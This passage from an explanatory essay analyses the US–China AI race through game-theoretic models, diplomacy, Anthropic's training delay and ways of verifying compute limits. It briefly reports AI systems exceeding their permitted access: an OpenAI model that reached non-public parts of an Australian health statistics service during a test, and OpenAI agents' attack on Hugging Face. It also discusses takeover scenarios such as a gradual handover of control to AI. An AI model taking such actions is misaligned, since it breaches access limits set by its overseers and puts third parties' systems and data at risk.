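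The United States and China are somewhere between the last two columns. Each can test the other's released models, but neither can easily test what the other's laboratories are still working on.

### What if the better team can lose?

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

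P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × d))

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If d is 0.1, the leader wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 99% of the time when m is 50. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Two states that learn each other's abilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, openness made the race more dangerous when decisiveness (m) was above about 6 and safer when it was below.

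They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America hurried to build its own. By 1961, when America discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily and pressed ahead despite some scientists' worries about safety. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are a weak test of it.

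For AI, a belief in recursive self-improvement is partly a belief that the race is decisive, since a small lead would grow quickly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at states that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They assume that democracies care more, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war, but they didn't test this for technology. In their model, a careful state takes fewer precautions when racing a reckless rival than when racing another careful one. A real difference in risk tolerance could therefore be hard to see, because the more cautious country would start to behave like the other.

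### Same preferences, different choices

A country's position in the race can by itself make a large difference to how it behaves. For example, two risk-neutral countries might both value winning at 1, losing at 0.2 and disaster at 0. Either can go faster by cutting its safety work, but doing so brings a 20% chance of disaster.

The laggard has a 10% chance of winning if it stays safe, so its prospects are worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. Cutting safety raises its chance to 40%, provided there is no disaster. Its prospects are then worth 0.8 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.42, so it cuts safety. The leader would only raise its chance from 90% to 95% by doing the same, and that gain isn't worth a 20% chance of disaster.

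| | Stays safe | Cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard, if losing is worth 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Leader, if losing is worth 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Laggard, if losing is worth 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The leader and the laggard would swap behaviour if they swapped places, though an observer might conclude that the laggard was by nature more willing to take risks. The last row shows that the laggard also stays safe if losing isn't so bad. With these odds, it cuts safety only if losing is worth less than about 0.52.

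The leader may not stay careful for long. Once the laggard has cut safety, the leader's chance of winning falls to 60%, and the added danger lowers the value of its prospects to 0.54. If cutting its own safety would bring its chance of winning back up to 85%, its prospects would improve slightly, to 0.56, even though two separate 20% chances of disaster would combine to 36%. The laggard's prospects would then fall to 0.20, below the 0.28 it had when both were safe, but it couldn't improve them by becoming careful again on its own.

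Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled such gaps in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, allowing the laggard to catch up over time. They found that a laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable, but behaves safely when it has little hope of winning. In the example above, a country that could only raise its chance of winning from 1% to 5% would still behave safely, even if it valued losing at 0.2. Helping a weak competitor become a middling one can therefore make a race more dangerous, while helping a hostile and capable one catch up can make it safer.

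They also found that safety research can backfire. Suppose losing is worth 0.8 and research reduces the danger of cutting corners from 20% to 5%. The laggard's expected payoff from cutting corners rises from 0.70 to 0.84, while staying safe gives it 0.82. It therefore starts cutting corners, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 5%. If losing is worth only 0.2, the laggard was already cutting corners, so the same research lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%. Safety research is thus most clearly useful between bitter enemies, who would cut corners anyway.

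China looks more like a laggard that could catch up than one with no hope of doing so, since its best released models are only months behind. That gives its developers a reason to take fewer precautions, however cautious they are by temperament. But a model of the race with only one leader leaves out the competition among American companies.

### Does fear of losing make people reckless?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of this on 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on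 the group.

The researchers also used a separate task to measure each participant's willingness to take risks, but this didn't significantly predict who would choose unsafe development. People also didn't behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices much better. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round.

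Participants who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to take risks, but this evidence is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one model and not significant in another, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The experiment also left out shared disasters, because only the person who took the risk could suffer the setback. Still, it supports the idea that the state of the race predicts a competitor's next move better than a personality test does.

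Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) offers an explanation of why people who are losing might gamble. It argues that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. When offered a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of people took the sure sum. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. In both cases most people chose the option with the worse average result.

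The reference point can also reverse a choice in the race. If losing is worth 0.7, a risk-neutral laggard stays safe, and so does a cautious one that values each outcome at the square root of its worth. But a laggard that thinks of victory as rightfully its own will see losing as a loss of 0.3 and disaster as a loss of 1. If it feels each loss as its square root, losing hurts about 0.55, more than half as much as disaster. It then cuts safety, because the expected pain is 0.46 if it does and 0.49 if it stays safe.

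Prospect theory is harder to apply to states than to individuals, because nobody can observe a government's reference point. American officials might see a Chinese victory as the loss of a lead they are used to having. Chinese officials might see permanent second place as the loss of a position that China held for centuries. The theory would then predict that both governments take more risks. But an analyst who chooses the reference point afterwards can explain almost any decision. Most of the evidence for the theory also comes from individuals making small or imaginary bets.

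### Patience and the approach of AGI

Patience matters most when rivals deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two countries choose each year whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

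Over many years, each country can threaten to race for ever if the other cheats once. Cheating gains 2 in the first year (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, which is the value today of receiving 1 next year. With a discount factor of δ, all the later years together count for δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the first. Restraint holds if

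δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

where T is the reward for racing alone, R the reward for mutual restraint and P the result when both race.

A discount factor of 0.5 means a discount rate of 100% a year, and few governments are that impatient. A patient state might have a factor of 0.95, and an impatient one that discounts at 20% a year would have a factor of 0.83. Both states would show restraint because their factors are above 0.5.

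The result changes if the contest may end soon. If there is a 50% chance each year that one side builds AGI and the game stops, the patient state's discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and it now does better by cheating even though it is as patient as before. The patient state starts cheating once the yearly chance of an ending passes 47%, an expected wait of about 2.1 years. The impatient state starts at 40%, or 2.5 years. A large difference in patience therefore moves the threshold by only about five months, while shortening the expected wait from ten years to two makes both states cheat.

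Catching cheating quickly also helps. If the countries could detect a violation and respond within six months instead of a year, the factor for each half-year would be about 0.69, and restraint would survive the same 50% yearly chance of an ending. But the temptation to race may also grow. If a country racing alone could win a prize worth 20 instead of 5, restraint would require a factor of at least 0.89. The patient state's factor would be lower than that even with AGI ten years away.

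The repeated game is also unrealistic because each year starts afresh, whereas a country that races for a year keeps what it has learned. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, let the gap between competitors change. They find that a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard then has something to lose each year by cheating.

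### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

If disaster is likely enough or bad enough, racing alone stops being attractive and the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a simple model in which winning safely is worth 1, the status quo 0 and disaster −D, and any country that builds superintelligence has a probability p of causing disaster. Racing against a rival that has paused is worthwhile only if (1 − p) is greater than p × D, which means p must be below 1/(1 + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

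Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it isn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Each side then needs to be able to check what the other is doing, but it doesn't need patience to keep its word, because cheating doesn't benefit it even in the first year.

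*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that one model can produce both games. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on the size of the gap between the countries and how much they mind a catastrophe. Both pause if they mind enough and race if they mind too little. In between, some conditions require trust, while under others the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing, much as in the worked example. The paper also finds that states confident that superintelligence is feasible are more willing to race. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can change the assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds.

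RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a less hopeful result. Both countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. If the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. The economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result for companies. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a reckless race can happen even if no one likes taking risks.

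Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between American laboratories and China is real. The game the two countries are playing depends on their leaders' beliefs about disaster, which outsiders know little about.

Patience becomes important again if a disaster would come slowly, because an impatient government gives less weight to distant harm and so accepts a higher risk of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that some catastrophes could happen long after the first AGI, for example if people gradually handed over control to AI systems. Suppose the winner enjoys its prize at once but faces a possible disaster ten years later that is nine times as bad as the prize is good. A state that discounts the future at 5% a year would race only if the chance of disaster were below about 18%, while one that discounts at 20% would accept a chance of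 up to 69%.

### Would the winner take all?

Much of this depends on how bad losing is. If the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, losing might be worth 0.2 or less. If the loser can catch up or buy the technology a year later, losing might be worth 0.8, and the laggard in the worked example has no reason to cut corners.

The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive starts with the speed of research. If AI research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. The leader could also copy the AI systems doing its research and set the copies to work on weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that such a country could find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. Nuclear weapons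 would then no longer protect the rival. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent fears that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient.

Sheehan doubts this, and says that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe. Their scepticism is understandable, because a disarming strike would have to destroy almost every warhead. China has about 600. An attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave about six, enough to destroy several American cities. The attacker would also have to rely on a new, untested system and would have only one attempt.

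Rendall and colleagues cite two further objections. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a threatened country could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead, and Soviet spying probably did bring forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Countries also have to manufacture new weapons and train troops to use them, which software can't speed up as easily as research.

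These objections are strong against a quick and complete victory but weaker against a large, incomplete advantage, such as much better cyberweapons or faster economic growth, which could still make losing very unpleasant. A false belief in decisive advantage could start a race as easily as a true one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list decisive advantage among four assumptions behind the argument for racing. The others are that AGI is feasible soon, that it matters greatly which country controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The last is doubtful, at least for China's central government.

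### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country approached a decisive advantage, threatened rivals would sabotage its project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to start with spying and hacking and, if that failed, perhaps to attack data centres. Each country would know this and so hold back. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

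The threat of sabotage has to be fairly reliable to deter a secret sprint. Suppose two equal countries each have an even chance of winning, and that winning is worth 1 and losing 0.2. Each country's expected value is then 0.6. A secret sprint would raise one country's chance of winning to 90%, for an expected value of 0.92, but successful sabotage would cut that chance to 10%, for an expected value of 0.28. The sprint is worthwhile unless the rival has at least a 50% chance of discovering and stopping it.

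Satellites can easily spot a large new data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an existing one. If AI is improving itself in existing data centres, a rival may not know when to act, and it may have only weeks. A country could also spread its computing over many sites or put it underground. Sabotage might only delay a project, so the rival would have to keep repeating it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to an AGI race. A country that launches a nuclear attack can expect retaliation, so the more destructive the war would be, the more the country must stand to gain for an attack to make sense. In an AGI race, a country that waits may suffer the disaster anyway because its rival causes it, so the severity of the disaster gives neither side a reason to wait. The threat of sabotage could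 take the place of retaliation, but only if the sabotage would come before deployment.

The race could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country which expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has an incentive to attack first, particularly if the rival can't credibly promise not to use that advantage. Even a patient and cautious government may prefer a dangerous attack now if it believes it will be at its rival's mercy in a year. Sabotage is also a poor way to restrain a country that is only trying to catch up, because its data centres would be hard to tell apart from those of a country trying to win.

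## Would either country slow down if the other did?

Many people in the American AI industry say that China leaves them no choice about how fast they work. Thompson often hears them make the case in four steps:

1. America should slow AI development before someone builds a machine that people can't control.
2. It can't do that unless China slows down as well.
3. China won't.
4. America therefore can't.

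The conclusion follows if the second and third steps are true, but both are less certain than they sound. A Chinese official who wanted to slow down could likewise argue that America won't, and quote Trump as evidence. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each country sees the other as the problem. If both governments reason this way, neither will find out what the other would have accepted.

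### Does America have to wait for China?

America could slow down briefly and keep its lead even if China did not slow down. The best released Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind. If the gap is six months and American developers use three of them for safety work, they will still be three months ahead. People who expect recursive self-improvement reasonably object that a three-month lead will soon matter much more than it does now, so America should save it for when the models become really dangerous.

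A long delay would cost America its lead, but China might then pull ahead more slowly than it caught up, because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and move at full speed while they have someone to copy and at half speed once they don't. If America stopped for a year, they would catch up after six months and finish the year three months ahead. If they could keep moving at full speed without anyone to copy, they would finish six months ahead.

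The United States can take some precautions without slowing down relative to China. Better protection against theft, for example, would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to benefit from American work.

### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Biden's officials held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), China's main complaint about American AI policy. China's commerce ministry apparently counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under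 the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The two statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Neither statement limits what developers may build or how fast.

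By mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). EconoTimes also reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a test. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing, because the developer was American but the system belonged to a third country and the harm was apparently small. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

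The governments don't seem to have announced a separate round of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi did discuss AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two sides described the conversation differently:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
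- Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
- The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. It reports only that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

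If Bessent is right, the two leaders' new understanding goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons by covering other weapons too. But China hasn't published any such commitment, and nobody has defined a "major" military action. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The largest voluntary delay so far came from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei wanted the time for work on security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

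Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. If it finished a new model every four months, its researchers would spend about 11% of their time without the newest one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A hypothetical example shows how the effect could be so small. Suppose Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, makes up for four of the six weeks. Anthropic would then reach a given dangerous capability two weeks later than planned. This postpones the capability's first arrival only if Anthropic would have been first, and only until the next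 company reaches it. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of being first and a competitor would have followed a week later, the average postponement would be 0.4 × 7 days, or just under three days.

If every leading American company had joined the delay, the full two weeks would have counted, because the best Chinese models are more than two weeks behind. But competitors who agreed to slow down together could face lawsuits under American antitrust law. A government order would avoid that problem.

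Two to three days is a poor measure of the delay's total value, because Anthropic's models may be safer when released. Outsiders can't tell how much safer, or how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have needed anyway.

No Chinese developer seems to have responded to Anthropic's six-week delay with one of its own. A Chinese company has little reason to do so while OpenAI and Google continue, and even a sympathetic one would still be months behind. Anthropic's decision is therefore very weak evidence of how China would respond if the whole American industry slowed down.

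### Would Beijing accept a limit?

Xi has called for human control of AI at two summits in a row. In Washington he said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to ensure it (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). His government could probably enforce a limit on its own companies, since it already decides which chatbots they may offer to the public. It also supports international bodies more readily than Washington does. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris that the United States refused to sign, and that July Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation with America promising.

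None of this has required China to give up much. The Paris declaration set no limit on how capable a model could be, and "human control" is compatible with any speed of development as long as developers believe they are in control.

Beijing also has reasons to distrust an American proposal. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls further (Asia Times (2026)). Washington did so three days before the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chow reports that former American officials have defended the AI talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which would give Chinese officials who read it good reason to say little.

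The kind of limit would matter a great deal. Under a freeze, both countries would stop where they are, so America would keep its lead for as long as the freeze lasted, and Chinese companies would have to give up on closing the gap. Under a ceiling, neither country could build a model above a fixed level of ability. If the ceiling were set at the level of today's best American models, American developers would have to stop immediately, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up, which would take another three to eight months. A limit on compute could be worse for China than a freeze on models, because America has far more chips and the limit might make that advantage permanent.

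China made a similar objection about nuclear weapons. When the first Trump administration asked it to join America's arms talks with Russia in 2020, a senior Chinese diplomat replied that China would be happy to take part if America first came down to China's level. America then had more than ten times as many warheads. Xi has since become more willing to discuss the subject, and met Trump and Vladimir Putin in November 2026 at a summit that ended with calls for fewer nuclear weapons. But a country can more easily accept a limit once it has caught up, and China's arsenal has grown a great deal since 2020.

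Beijing would probably reject a freeze, at least while it is behind. It might consider a ceiling, especially if America also relaxed its chip controls, but that is a guess. Washington doesn't appear to have publicly offered either one, so people who say China won't slow down are predicting how it would respond to such an offer.

### Would Washington?

Trump has rejected a slowdown more plainly than Xi has. Hours before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). He claimed that China agreed. In Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

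Trump's reasons also cast doubt on the four-step argument as an account of American policy. People who say America can't slow down unless China does usually imply that America would slow down if China did. But four days after Xi left Washington, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, because America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). On that view, even a sincere Chinese offer to slow down together would be unwelcome. Bessent likewise says American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

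Trump has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying America would "lose the race to China". But in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by KSL, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. The poll didn't show how many would still favor slowing down if China carried on.

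Washington is more open to narrow limits aimed at particular dangers. On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue with China would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). China's public summary didn't list those subjects. The Trump administration has also reportedly sought a pause in AI research on encryption, partly to keep the results from China. Trump came back from Shenzhen in favour of some guardrails, however small. A shared list of pre-release tests therefore seems much more likely than an agreement to slow down.

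### What could each side check?

If one government can't tell whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down, it is unlikely to keep its own for long. Some parts of AI development are much easier to detect than others.

Large data centres are the easiest to detect. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 150 megawatts, as much electricity as roughly 120,000 American homes, and its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold that California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model, a site of that size could exceed the limit in about 29 days at typical efficiency. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months, but it would use only about 15 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre.

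A fixed limit also weakens over time, so the two governments would have to keep lowering it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After 16 months, the hidden site could therefore match the banned model in about ten weeks without breaking the limit.

Counting chips would help inspectors find hidden sites, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Smuggling shows that chips are hard to track after a sale, but a chip could help prove its location by replying to a signal from a trusted server, which times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be less than 300 kilometres from the server. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about alleged hidden controls, so they would probably object to an American chip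 that reported its position. Inspectors would also have to count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Finding the chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, because a data centre that serves customers looks much the same from outside as one where thousands of AI agents are working on a better model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check the records from a sample of chips against the developer's account of its training. Both governments would have to let inspectors into their most valuable data centres, and the method would still miss a researcher's new idea or a more efficient algorithm that nobody had used yet.

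Incident reports are easier to agree on but depend more on honesty. An outside victim can reveal an incident that a government has kept quiet, as Hugging Face could have done if OpenAI had hidden its agents' attack. An accident that stays inside a laboratory has no outside witness, and a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed or disclosed. EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, although distrust between the governments could hinder it.

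Britain wants more countries to take part. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The British government hasn't proposed that the compact limit the speed of development, which may make it easier for the United States and China, both G20 members, to sign. Trump would still have to drop some of his opposition to global rules.
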